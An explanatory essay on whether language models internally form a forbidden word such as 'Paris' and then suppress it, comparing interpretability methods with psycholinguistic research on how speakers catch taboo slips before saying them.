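# Whether language models form unwanted outputs internally and then suppress them

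## What would it mean for a model to form a word and then remove it?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it piece by piece. Users and developers often forbid them to produce certain outputs, such as a particular word, dangerous instructions, or an answer on some topic. When a model complies, its output does not show how. The network may have made the forbidden word its leading candidate partway through its computation and then suppressed it, or the word may never have been a likely candidate.

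Psychologists asked a similar question about human speech decades earlier. In one type of experiment, volunteers silently read pairs of words from a screen and must now and then say a pair aloud. Before a pair such as "tool kits", they read pairs with the same two opening sounds in the opposite order, which tempts them to swap the sounds and say a vulgar phrase. Motley, Camden and Baars reported in 1982 that people swap sounds less often when the result is taboo, and that their skin reacts even when they say the pair correctly. Nooteboom and Quené (2008) take this to show that the taboo words were present in inner speech until the speaker edited them out. However, Teghipco, Okada and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production*, wrote that people may rarely misspeak either because the speech system is so finely tuned that it makes few errors,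 or because it makes more errors and corrects them before they are spoken. They wrote that strong direct evidence for such correction was sparse.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gives an example for models. A user asks for the capital of France and tells the model not to use the word "Paris". Quite often the model answers "Paris" anyway. Sometimes it complies, with something like "the city on the Seine", and then one can ask what happened to "Paris" inside the model before it answered.

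### How a model produces a token

Before Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Rana studied, processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens. English tokens are mostly close to whole words, often with a space attached, but a German title used as an example in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) has 12 words and 27 tokens. "Paris" can begin an answer with or without a leading space, capitalised or not, and many other names take several tokens, so banning a word in practice means banning a handful of token sequences.

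Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. *Reviser* (2026), a paper about a text-editing model that also lists the dimensions of ordinary ones, gives 3,584 numbers per vector for this size of Qwen. The vectors pass through 28 layers. Every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and a layer changes that vector only by adding to it. Two parts of the layer do the adding. Attention brings in information from the residual streams at other positions, which is how the position where the answer starts can draw on "France" or on "do not". The feed-forward part, as lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) put it, processes just one token. If h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are what attention and the feed-forward part contribute there, then

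h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The result is a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if one treats the final rescaling as fixed. Rana could therefore split the final logit of a forbidden word into positive and negative shares from each layer's attention, each feed-forward part and the starting vector. Layers can only add to the stream, not delete from it. If early layers have written "Paris" into the stream, a later layer can counter it only by adding a vector that points the other way or one that raises a competing token's logit.

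A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter here, and this has a consequence for the whole subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Paris" has a logit of 10, one rival has 7, and everything else is negligible. "Paris" then has a probability of about 95 per cent. Take 6 off its logit and it drops to about 5 per cent. Leave "Paris" alone and add 6 to the rival, and it drops to exactly the same figure. A fall in a word's probability does not by itself show that anything pushed against the word.

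The program that runs the model must then choose a token. It may always take the most probable one, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities. Rana used both methods, and limited the random draws to the most probable tokens that together cover 90 per cent of the probability. Under that limit, a word with a probability of 5 per cent never appears if another has 95 per cent, though without the limit it would appear in about one draw in twenty. A word's absence from a single answer is therefore weak evidence of anything, and so is its presence, because an unlucky draw can produce a word that the network ranked low.

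The chosen token joins the text, the network runs again on the longer text, and so on until it produces a special end marker.

All of this describes a run with fixed weights, the numbers set by training. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish four stages of training. The first, pretraining on huge amounts of text, yields a base model that continues whatever text it receives. The other three, together called post-training, are instruction tuning on examples of requests and responses, preference alignment, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference alignment matters most for forbidden outputs. It uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. In Jurafsky and Martin's words, it "tells the language model what not to say". This can produce either a network that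 has lost the tendency toward the rejected response, and so has nothing to remove in later runs, or one that still begins to form that response internally but has acquired a further process that suppresses it every time. Both would satisfy the training objective, which scores only the output text.

### Where removal could take place

One possibility is that the model forms and removes the word between layers, while computing a single token. For example, "Paris" might be the top candidate at the answer position by layer 24 but not by layer 28. Users wouldn't see this change, because the program reads out only the final layer.

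Removal could also take place across token positions. The residual stream at the word "France" may already carry "Paris" several tokens before an answer begins. Later positions can read that stream through attention but cannot alter it, because information flows only from earlier text to later text. Removal across positions can therefore only mean that later positions don't read the earlier material or cancel what they read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment that suggests little cancelling may be needed. The prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. The researchers added a vector for "lightning" to the stream during the user's message. The model named lightning where its answer called for the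 report, but not earlier in the answer. A concept can therefore be present at one position without affecting most later tokens, even if no process has removed it.

Word order also matters because information flows only from earlier words to later ones. If the ban on "Paris" comes after the question, the network has computed the streams for "the capital of France" before it reaches the ban, so the ban cannot keep "Paris" from arising there. If the ban comes first, as in the prompts Rana used for measurement, it can affect how the network processes the question from the start.

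The third place is the written text. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may contain "Paris" along with a reminder that the user has excluded it. A model can also start on the wrong word and correct itself in the next few tokens. This is the easiest case to observe and the nearest to a speaker's audible "I mean". It is also the one in which the word stays on record, because an ordinary model can only append. (*Reviser* describes an exception, a model that writes and edits by moving a cursor.)

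A model removing a word is different from a separate program removing it. *Antislop* (2025) describes a sampler that detects overused words and backtracks when one appears. In its example, after the text "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. The sampler multiplies the banned word's probability by 10 to the power −10s, where s is the strength of the ban. At s = 0.2 the probability falls to 0.0099, still well above that of "Mural", so "Tapestry" is still chosen. At s = 1 it falls almost to zero. The word forms and is then suppressed, but the checker is a separate program, so its success is no evidence of a checker inside the network. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the party game Taboo, compares listing a forbidden word in the prompt, which leaves the model to avoid it, with two outside interventions: blocking the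 word's tokens during generation and altering the model's internal representations.

### Stored, active, about to be said

Three claims about a word tend to run together in this literature, and they need different evidence.

The weakest sense of forming a word is that the information is in the network. Qwen's weights store the link between France and Paris even when the model is translating a recipe or not running at all. Every account of the missing "Paris" assumes this.

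A stronger claim is that the word is active in this run, meaning that the residual stream at this position carries a representation of "Paris" that can affect what follows. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found that they could recover prohibited concepts from a model's internal states even though the model avoided the words. Recovery alone is weak evidence of activity when the prompt has just named the concept, because the internal states are bound to contain some trace of what the model has read. They also found that the concepts influenced attention and measurably shaped the text that followed, which is stronger evidence that the concepts were active in this sense.

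Neither finding shows that the word was about to be said. For that to be true, the word must have been the leading candidate for the next token at some stage, and the model would have written it if nothing further had intervened. The Anthropic study has a clear example of a word that was active but not about to be written. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", their method for reading intermediate layers showed "orange" as the top word over a range of layers. In the final layers the reading switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. Although "orange" was strongly active, the model was never on course to write it. The study describes such concepts as ones the model is "poised to verbalize", meaning that it could put them into words if the occasion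 arose, but in everyday English the phrase suggests something more imminent.

The distinction applies to speakers as well. The volunteer with the "tool kits" card has known the vulgar word for years, and the preceding pairs may have made it active. A change in skin conductance is consistent with the word being active, but it takes a further inference to conclude that the volunteer was about to say the phrase.

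### Four accounts of the missing "Paris"

Rana measured the probability of the forbidden word with and without the ban. The difference is how much the ban suppressed the word, but several mechanisms could produce the same difference.

On the *editing account*, the question makes "Paris" the leading candidate, and a later process responds to it by removing it, much as a speaker catches a slip in inner speech. On the *competition account*, the question pushes toward "Paris" while the ban pushes away from it, whether or not "Paris" is leading, and the sum of the two determines the output. Some psychologists describe speech in similar terms. *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms* (Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues, 2020), for example, describes two speech plans active at once, one of which the speaker has to suppress. On the *diversion account*, the ban takes effect early and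 turns the computation toward another kind of response, such as a description of the city, before "Paris" has formed as an answer. On the *mention account*, "Paris" is active inside the network only because the prompt contains the word or hints at it, so any trace of it that the instruments detect comes from the instruction.

| Account | What one should find inside the network | What would count against it |
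|---|---|---|
| Editing | "Paris" leads at some stage and then falls. Disabling the later process lets "Paris" out. If an experimenter keeps "Paris" from rising, the later process has nothing to do and stays quiet. | "Paris" never leads, or the push against it is just as strong when "Paris" has not risen. |
| Competition | Some components push toward "Paris" while others push away, in overlapping layers. The outcome follows from the sizes of the pushes. | The push away begins only once "Paris" leads, and depends on that lead. |
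| Diversion | Another response takes shape early, and "Paris" stays low at the answer position throughout. Disabling late components does not bring it back; undoing the early effect of the ban does. | "Paris" leads at the answer position in runs that end with a different answer. |
| Mention | "Paris" is equally active when the prompt names it but asks for the capital of Italy. It is absent when the ban avoids the name, as in "do not mention any cities". | "Paris" is as active under a ban on all cities as under a ban that names it. |

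Unlike the other accounts, the mention account explains why "Paris" is visible in the network but not why it is missing from the answer. The question about Italy needs no further explanation, since "Paris" was never a likely answer. But without the ban, the model would very probably have answered "Paris" to the question about France, so the mention account needs a second account there, most naturally diversion, to explain why it didn't. Mentioning a word can even work against compliance. In 27 per cent of the failures Rana examined, the instruction that named the word had made it more probable.

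Distinguishing diversion from competition requires looking at logits, not just probabilities. The probability of "Paris" can fall because a rival's logit has risen, as in the invented example above, and if nothing also pushes against "Paris", that looks more like diversion. Timing helps too, but a weak early diversion could leave "Paris" half-formed before a late push finishes suppressing it. That case would fit neither description cleanly, and there is no reason to expect a trained network's mechanisms to fall neatly into one category or the other.

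Editing and competition are the hardest pair to separate, because both can make "Paris" rise and then fall across the layers. Suppose a feed-forward part at layer 23 adds a large push toward "Paris", and attention at layer 26 adds a larger push away, each responding only to the prompt. Anyone reading the intermediate state would see the word form and disappear, even though the second push would have happened without the first. In editing, the later push responds to the candidate word. This can be tested by suppressing "Paris" at layer 23, leaving the prompt unchanged, and measuring whether the push at layer 26 shrinks. If it does, something in the later layer was reacting to the word itself. If it stays the same size, the two pushes were independent and their effects simply added together.

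## How do we know that speakers catch taboo words before saying them?

People who collect slips of the tongue from conversation may mishear them or guess wrongly what the speaker meant to say. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these problems led psychologists to induce slips in the laboratory, where they can predict and record the errors. Slips that speakers stop in time are even harder to study because no one hears them. Most of the evidence that people silently form taboo words and then hold them back comes from one laboratory task.

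### Setting up a slip

The task is called SLIP, short for Spoonerisms of Laboratory-Induced Predisposition. A spoonerism is an exchange of sounds between words, as when "barn door" comes out as "darn bore". Bernard Baars and Michael Motley introduced the task in 1974. It builds on an effect seen in a children's trick, in which someone who has said "poke" many times is asked what the white of an egg is called and may answer "yolk".

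In *Self-monitoring and feedback*, Nooteboom and Quené (2008) describe a task in which participants silently read word pairs that appear about a second apart. "Dove ball", "deer back" and "dark bone" all have a d followed by a b. The next pair, "barn door", reverses the two sounds. About a second later, a buzz or a row of question marks signals the participant to say the last pair aloud. Participants don't know in advance which pairs they will have to say, so they have to be ready for any of them. After several d–b pairs, a few participants say "darn bore" instead of "barn door".

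To test taboo words, the experimenter chooses target pairs that turn rude when their first sounds are swapped, such as "tool kits", which becomes "cool tits". Control pairs turn into something harmless. No taboo word appears on the screen, and participants often don't know what the experiment is about. In *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* (2023), Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues told their French-speaking volunteers that it was a memory experiment and gave them a sham recall test at the end.

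The task produces few slips. In the experiments that Nooteboom and Quené surveyed, participants made the full exchange on between 0.8 and 8.2 per cent of target pairs. Many researchers therefore also count partial exchanges such as "darn door". Nooteboom and Quené criticise this because different kinds of error may have different causes. Motley told the Brussels team that his group had trouble when they moved the task to a computer. Their old apparatus, a memory drum, made a rhythmic "ka-chunk", and he suspected that the sound had been important to the technique.

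### The skin-conductance result

Motley, Camden and Baars reported a lower rate of taboo exchanges in 1981 and again in 1982. By itself, this is weak evidence that speakers catch taboo words before saying them, because a rude phrase may be less likely to form in the first place in someone sitting in a university laboratory.

The researchers measured how well participants' skin conducted electricity, which increases with emotional arousal because people sweat more. Participants showed a larger skin response and took longer to start speaking when they correctly said a pair like "tool kits" than a neutral pair. Since participants had neither seen nor said anything rude, the researchers reasoned that the arousal must have come from the taboo phrase that swapping the initial sounds would have made. They concluded that participants must have formed that phrase covertly and that some process must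 have stopped it.

Later descriptions differ on whether the arousal accompanied correct responses or partial errors. The usual account, given above, is that speakers said the pairs correctly. A psycholinguistics glossary, in its entry on *galvanic skin response*, instead gives the example of a person who starts on the rude phrase but ends up saying "cool kits". Someone who says "cool" had certainly begun the exchange, but the arousal could be a reaction to hearing the mistake. When someone correctly says "tool kits", there is no audible mistake to react to, but also no audible sign that they had planned the wrong phrase.

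The rude phrase could also have been active without the participant being about to say it, since people notice puns without intending to make them. Skin conductance is slow, and usually starts to rise a second or more after its cause. It therefore can't show whether the phrase came to mind before the participant spoke or only afterwards, when the participant realised what "tool kits" might have become.

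### Counting the slips again

The clearest replication of the original finding on errors comes from Lübeck, where Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues gave each of 32 German-speaking students 152 taboo-prone and 152 neutral target pairs. The students made the exchange on 0.43 per cent of the taboo-prone pairs and 0.91 per cent of the neutral ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the whole experiment produced only about 21 taboo slips and 44 neutral ones.

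The Brussels team also recorded 21 taboo slips, but only 16 neutral ones. Their 55 participants each had 32 target pairs of each kind, so 37 slips is about one in every hundred trials. The difference between 21 and 16 was not significant. An experiment with so few slips can easily miss a real effect, but that can't fully explain the result, because about 12 of the 37 slips should have been taboo if taboo slips had been half as common as neutral ones, as in Lübeck. A better reason for caution is that three phrases accounted for 17 of the 21 taboo slips, and one of them alone for nine. The researchers suspect that this phrase was easy to produce because its two consonants, b and p, sound so alike. The result may therefore reflect a few French word pairs more than taboo words in general.

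In the same experiment, however, participants stayed silent at the signal significantly more often with taboo-prone pairs (30 times) than with neutral ones (seven times). A person who catches a rude phrase at the last moment and has nothing else ready might well stay silent. But all the silences came from only 12 people, and we can't tell from a silence what caused it. Half-finished slips offer a weaker hint. Of 14 partial exchanges on taboo-prone pairs, ten avoided the rude word, as "cool kits" does, and four contained it, but a split like that could easily arise by chance.

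Thieffry and colleagues do not think their result disproves Motley's editor. They take a Freudian approach and regard all slips, including neutral ones, as products of psychological defence. They also point out that a 2011 experiment by Severens, Janssens and colleagues found somewhat more taboo slips than neutral ones, though again the difference was not significant. The original experiments and the one in Lübeck found that people make fewer taboo slips in this task, but two later experiments did not. The result is therefore not secure, and the argument for covert taboo words shouldn't depend on it.

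### Brain recordings

Severens and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 600 milliseconds after the signal to speak, a negative wave was larger for taboo-prone pairs than for neutral ones. They saw no such difference when the pair first appeared on the screen. In Lübeck, by contrast, the larger wave came 600 to 800 milliseconds after the pair appeared, before the signal to speak, and there was no difference after the signal.

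Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment contained more pairs that nobody had to say, which may have delayed the effect until the moment of speaking. This is plausible, since people who seldom have to speak may put off preparing. But they offered the explanation after seeing the results, and their own evidence is weak. They chose the time window by finding where the two curves differed most, and only one of the six electrodes they analysed showed a significant difference by itself.

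It is also unclear what the wave reflects. Möller, Jansma and colleagues (2007), in *What the brain does before the tongue slips*, used only neutral exchanges and found a larger wave when participants went on to make the slip. They interpreted it as a sign that two competing speech plans were active at once. A larger wave accompanied slips that people made in this experiment and slips that they presumably avoided in another. Competition between plans could explain both results, while the removal of a planned slip could explain only the second, so these recordings support the competition account at least as well as the editing account.

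In 2012 Severens, Kühn and colleagues ran the taboo task in a brain scanner. They found more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region near the front of the brain that other researchers had linked to stopping an action in response to an outside signal. They proposed that the social rule against taboo words had become an internal stop signal. But the region was also active when people held back neutral slips, and some researchers associate it with distraction rather than stopping.

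Teghipco and colleagues used tongue twisters instead of word pairs. A neutral one was "gun bulb buck gull". In the matching version, "fun bulb buck full", a slip on the third word can produce a taboo word. Participants saw each set of four words for three seconds, then recited it from memory in time with a flashing mark, either mouthing the words silently or only imagining them. They pressed a button to report whether they had recited it correctly, and the researchers excluded every trial with a reported error from the analysis.

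In the 34 people analysed, the left posterior middle temporal gyrus, a region that helps with finding words, was more active for tongue twisters whose slips would produce taboo words than for neutral ones. The effect also appeared in imagined speech alone. Teghipco and colleagues took it as evidence of internal correction, because only the potential error differed between the conditions. They also expected more activity for twisters whose slips would produce nonwords, since an internal checker should catch those too, but they found no difference. An effect specific to taboo words could equally come from correction or from the attention that taboo words attract.

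### When the taboo word is on the screen

Picture naming produces many more errors than SLIP. Elisah Dhooge and Robert Hartsuiker published two picture-naming experiments in 2011, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Watch Your Language! Of Course–But How Do We Actually Do That?* They showed 20 Dutch speakers drawings with an unrelated word across each one and asked them to name the drawing. They told the participants that if they weren't making mistakes, they weren't going fast enough. The participants said the word instead of the drawing's name on 21 per cent of trials when the word was neutral, but on only 9 per cent when it was taboo. Another 20 people, who were told to be accurate as well as quick, never said the word by mistake. They took 841 milliseconds to name a drawing with a taboo word on it and 803 milliseconds to name one with a neutral word.

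Dhooge and Hartsuiker argued that only self-monitoring predicted this combination of slower and more accurate responses. If attention blocked taboo words more effectively than neutral ones, people should make fewer errors but also answer faster. If taboo words drew attention, people should answer more slowly and make more errors. A monitor that intercepts a taboo response and then checks the next response more carefully would produce both effects.

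The slowing now seems less likely to come from a monitor. Hansen, McMahon and de Zubicaray (2019), in *The neurobiology of taboo language processing*, repeated the naming task in a scanner. Among the 19 people with usable data, taboo words slowed naming by 94 milliseconds, but the right inferior frontal gyrus showed no significant extra activity. Hansen and colleagues favour the view that taboo words capture attention and so take longer to block. In an earlier experiment, they found the same slowing when they masked the written words, which should stop people from preparing them as spoken responses. They also cite work in which taboo words slowed people who answered questions about the drawings by pressing a button, and so had no spoken word to censor.

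Attention capture less easily explains why the taboo words slipped out less often. Hansen and colleagues couldn't test this, because errors of all kinds made up only about 2 per cent of their trials. The lower error rate is the part of the 2011 result that still favours a monitor. But a swear word stands out, so people may find it easier to tell apart from the name of the drawing.

Picture naming also has a simpler drawback for studying covert words. The participant has just read the taboo word, which explains why it is active. The mention account explains activation in language models the same way.

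### Reading the pair or preparing the phrase

SLIP avoids the drawback only if the printed pairs are innocent, and they may not be entirely so. Thieffry and colleagues asked 120 people online to rate how taboo their material was on a seven-point scale. The taboo-prone pairs averaged 1.5 and the neutral pairs 1.3, a small but statistically reliable difference. Since the raters weren't preparing to speak, the difference may have arisen because some of the words were slightly suggestive, or because some raters noticed the rude phrase that exchanging the sounds would produce. A volunteer in the laboratory could notice it too, and the skin response might then come from seeing the joke rather than from almost saying it. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues acknowledge that participants may work out the experiment's aim after a few trials. A conference abstract, *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*,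 raises a related worry about an early SLIP experiment on real and invented words. Its results might come from perception rather than speech, because the task involves so much silent reading.

Matching the words deals with part of this objection. In Lübeck, the target words in the two conditions were about equally common and had nearly the same ratings for pleasantness and arousal (2.63 in the taboo-prone condition and 2.68 in the neutral one for arousal), so the words are unlikely to have caused the difference in that experiment. But matching can't stop a reader from noticing what the pair would become, and the Lübeck team measured brain waves, not skin conductance.

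Timing could show whether an effect comes from reading the words or preparing to say them, but the two scalp recordings conflict. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues argue that differences between the words can't explain their result because the effect had ended by the time people were signalled to speak. That argument seems weak, since an effect of reading should appear just after the word pair does, as theirs did. The wave that Severens and colleagues recorded after the signal fits preparation for speech better. The tongue-twister study adds slight evidence that the effect comes from speaking, because people recited the words after they had left the screen, and the analysis modelled the time spent looking at them separately. Still, someone who noticed the rude possibility while reading could have kept it in mind while reciting.

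Experiments that interfere with control give better evidence that such phrases are about to be spoken. Nooteboom and Quené cite a 2004 study by Hamm, Junglas and Bredenkamp, who gave people a second, demanding task during SLIP. Participants made more slips, and in girls with anorexia the second task sharply increased slips related in meaning to their illness. This result makes more sense if the phrases were already competing with the intended ones and holding them back took effort. If people merely noticed the phrases as they read, there is no obvious reason why a second task would make them say the phrases more often. However, the words weren't taboo, and a second task might also make wrong phrases more likely to form.

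A simpler control could test what causes the skin response. Experimenters could have participants say "tool kits" after unrelated pairs, so that nothing encourages the exchange. They could also keep the original lead-in but have participants only read the pair, knowing that they won't have to speak. If the response persists in both conditions, reading is enough to cause it. If it occurs only with both the lead-in and the prospect of speaking, the case for a covertly prepared phrase is much stronger. Without that comparison, the skin result is better evidence that the taboo phrase was active than that the speaker was about to say it. It also doesn't show whether a monitor caught the phrase or a competing plan outweighed it.

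The feature of SLIP most worth copying in a study of language models is that nobody names the word. A prompt that forbids "Paris" by name is like a drawing with a swear word printed across it, because reading the word is enough to activate it. A prompt closer to SLIP would lead strongly to "Paris" without containing it and include a rule that excludes it only indirectly. Researchers would then look for signs of "Paris" inside the network when the model gives an acceptable answer, and compare those runs with runs on a prompt that differs as little as "gun bulb buck gull" differs from "fun bulb buck full". They would also have a better instrument than Motley did, because a rise in skin conductance shows that something aroused the speaker but not which word it was.

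## How do theories of speech explain the catching?

Speakers audibly revise about one utterance in ten, according to *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020). Psychologists have several incompatible theories of how a speaker could stop the vulgar version of "tool kits" without saying any of it. In some, a separate process checks the words the speaker has prepared. In others, the process that produces speech also signals the error. In a third group, there is no check, and certain slips form less often.

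### The perceptual loop

Most theories follow the psychologist Willem Levelt in dividing speech into stages. The speaker decides what to express, finds the words, and articulates them. *Word Production*, a handbook chapter by Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim, splits the middle stage into two steps. A person naming a picture of a cat first selects the word as an abstract unit and then retrieves its sounds. Saying "dog" is probably an error in the first step, while saying "cap" is more likely an error in the second. People with a word on the tip of their tongue seem to be stuck between the two steps, since they can sometimes give the grammatical gender of a noun whose sounds they can't retrieve. In the taboo experiments, a speaker who says "cool tits" has selected the right words but got their sounds wrong.

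Levelt proposed that speakers check their speech with the same system they use to understand other people. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (Nozari, 2020) quotes him as saying that "controlling one's own speech is like attending to somebody else's talk". In his perceptual loop theory, speech reaches the comprehension system by two routes. The outer loop runs through the ears, and the inner loop carries the planned sounds before the speaker articulates them. If the result doesn't match what the speaker meant, or doesn't suit the occasion, the speaker stops and repairs it. Psychologists call a repair covert if it comes before any of the error is audible, and overt if it comes afterwards, as in "v- horizontal", where the speaker had begun to say "vertical".

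The theory explains unusually well how speakers catch taboo words. A speaker who understands a planned phrase will also recognize whether it is rude, so the monitor doesn't need a special detector for rudeness.

Speakers need an inner loop because the outer one is too slow. Gauvin and Hartsuiker put the time needed to hear an error, recognise it and stop at 350 to 400 milliseconds, yet many interruptions come only about 140 milliseconds after the error begins. People also report slips when they recite tongue twisters silently. In one study, speakers who could not hear themselves over loud noise still detected 84 per cent of their errors in where the tongue or lips make a sound, compared with 92 per cent normally. For errors in voicing, such as "b" for "p", detection fell from 72 to 19 per cent. The speakers may therefore have detected errors by feeling their own movements as well as through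 inner speech.

### How long a check takes

In 2001 Hartsuiker and Kolk turned the perceptual loop into a computer model, with an estimated duration for every step. Nooteboom and Quené (2019), in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, list the values:

| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| Encoding the sounds | 110 ms per syllable |
| Selecting the plan for articulation | 100 ms per word |
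| Commanding the articulation | 100 ms per syllable |
| Hearing the word (outer loop only) | 50 ms per word |
| Parsing the word | 100 ms per word |
| Comparing it with the target | 50 ms per word |
| Interrupting | 150 ms per word |
| Planning a restart | 50 ms per word |

Suppose that a one-syllable word contains an error and that the inner check begins once the speaker has selected the plan. The command to speak takes 100 milliseconds, and then the word begins. Meanwhile, parsing, comparing and interrupting take 300 milliseconds, so the wrong word is audible for 200 milliseconds before the speaker stops. Nooteboom and Quené attribute the same average delay to the model. The inner loop is thus fast enough to explain "v- horizontal" but usually too slow to keep a slip silent.

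These are averages, and the durations vary. Sometimes speakers interrupt themselves before the first sound, so the repair is covert. The model also implies that covert repairs should be more common for later words in a phrase, because speakers plan ahead, which leaves more time between planning those words and saying them. In the SLIP task, volunteers have plenty of time to catch a rude phrase if it forms while they wait for the signal to speak, but very little if it forms only when they start to speak.

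Hartsuiker and Kolk assumed that speakers start planning a repair when they start to stop speaking. Planning a restart takes less time than carrying out an interruption, so the repair should often be ready when the speaker falls silent. Nooteboom and Quené tested this with two tongue-twister experiments. Pauses of zero milliseconds between the interruption and the repair were unusually common, as Hartsuiker and Kolk's model predicts. Nooteboom and Quené also found that stopping generally took longer than starting to speak, and concluded that covert repairs are rare.

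This is a problem for the editing account of taboo slips. In the Lübeck experiment, people made taboo exchanges about half as often as neutral ones, so if covert repair was responsible, it must have removed about half of the taboo ones. The long wait in the SLIP task might make that possible, but then the task would be a poor guide to ordinary speech. In 2008, Nooteboom and Quené had given covert repair a larger role, in a model where a hidden slip could come out as the correct phrase or as a different error.

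The outer loop has problems too. When Nooteboom and Quené measured the time from error to interruption in a SLIP experiment in 2017, they found two peaks about 500 milliseconds apart, which looked like the two loops. But loud noise did not reduce the number of late detections, so speakers can't have been detecting these errors by ear. However, a conference poster by Buch, Steinhauser and colleagues (2025), *Late speech error monitoring is impaired …*, reports that speakers were worse at monitoring late errors when they could not hear their own voice.

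Critics also ask why speakers don't hear an echo, if their comprehension system receives every word twice. Roelofs (2020, *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*) replies that the inner loop carries abstract sounds without acoustic detail, and that the comprehension system can keep inner and spoken words apart. He cites an experiment in which people silently translated words and listened for a particular sound in the translation. Counting aloud at the same time did not change the pattern of their response times. This shows that people can attend to inner speech while talking, though not that they routinely do.

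### Conflict between candidates

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed in 2011 that speakers detect errors using signals from within the speech production system. They used a small network in which units for meanings, words and sounds pass activation to one another. The features of a cat activate the word "cat", but a dog shares some of those features, so "dog" becomes active as well. After eight time steps the network selects the most active word, and after eight more it selects the most active sounds. Usually one candidate is much more active than the others. When the network makes an error, the top two typically have similar activation, and a monitor can treat this as a sign of an error.

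Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, measure the conflict at the moment of selection as

conflict = ln(1 / |A(cat) − A(dog)|)

where A is a word's activation. With invented numbers, suppose "cat" has an activation of 0.060 and "dog" 0.010. The gap is 0.050 and the conflict is ln(20), or about 3.0. If "cat" has 0.040 and "dog" 0.035, the gap is only 0.005 and the conflict rises to ln(200), or about 5.3. With a threshold of 4.25, one of the values that Burgess and Nozari tried, only the second case would count as a likely error.

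Swapping the two activations leaves the result unchanged, so the monitor doesn't need information about which word is right. This avoids an objection to an older theory, in which every stage of production had its own checker with its own copy of the correct answer. Critics asked why a speaker who already had the correct answer in that form wouldn't just say it.

However, a wrong word that is much more active than its rivals produces no warning. The formula also does not factor in what the words mean, so a rude candidate and a harmless one with the same activation cause the same conflict. To explain why people stop taboo slips more often, the theory needs an addition, such as a lower threshold for rude words or extra activation that makes them stronger rivals. A monitor could apply the lower threshold only if it already recognised rude words.

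The 2011 theory didn't say how speakers repair the errors they detect. Burgess and Nozari added a simple mechanism. Their network chooses a word at step 20, but activation continues to spread until step 25. If another word is more active by then, it replaces the first. This corrected 76 per cent of the network's errors but also turned 1.8 per cent of its correct words into errors. Only about 2 per cent of its words were wrong to begin with, so in 10,000 words it would fix about 150 errors and introduce about 175. If the network replaced words only when conflict exceeded 4.25, it would fix roughly 125 errors and introduce roughly 70.

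Under this mechanism, an unwanted word could lead at first and then fall behind without any process acting on it. "Dog" is ahead at step 20 and "cat" is ahead at step 25 only because support for "cat" kept building. The same could happen across a language model's layers, and researchers could mistake it for editing.

Even this version failed to reproduce one human result. When people in an experiment described cartoons in sentences such as "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window", they made more errors on the second noun phrase than on the first and repaired a larger share of them. The network repaired a slightly smaller share of its errors on the second phrase. To match the human result, Burgess and Nozari had to add a control process that keeps a running average of conflict and strengthens the input when that average is high.

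### The evidence from aphasia

If speakers catch their errors through comprehension, people whose comprehension is damaged should catch fewer of them. Nozari (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, tested this in people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Their ability to detect their own errors correlated strongly with their production skills, as estimated by the two-step network, but not significantly with their comprehension. Patients with weak connections between meanings and words detected few errors of meaning, and those with weak connections between words and sounds detected few errors of sound. Conflict monitoring predicts this, because weak connections make the gap between candidates a less reliable sign of error.

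Roelofs points out that the patients' recorded corrections, such as "dog … cat", came after they had said the wrong word aloud, so they could have heard the mistake. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz accept that people may use comprehension to check what they have said aloud. Roelofs also cites a study of 48 stroke patients in which comprehension and self-monitoring did correlate.

He adds that a comprehension-based monitor must compare what it has understood with what the speaker intended, and that damage to this comparison could leave someone with good comprehension and poor monitoring. Damage to only the route from the ears can leave someone with poor comprehension and good monitoring. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe a woman whose hearing was physically intact but who could barely understand speech or recognise other sounds. She still corrected many of her sound errors, though she ignored her errors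 of meaning. Roelofs notes that she could also pick out pictures whose names rhymed, which suggests that her inner speech had survived. His reply is fair, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any combination of good and bad comprehension and monitoring, so the aphasia data now offer little support for it.

People with aphasia sometimes reject a word without offering another. Nozari cites a study in which such rejections were much more common for errors of meaning (38 per cent) than for errors of sound (8 per cent), and came faster than repairs. The speakers seem to have known that the word was wrong before they had a better one, which is hard to explain if errors are caught only when a faster competing word takes over.

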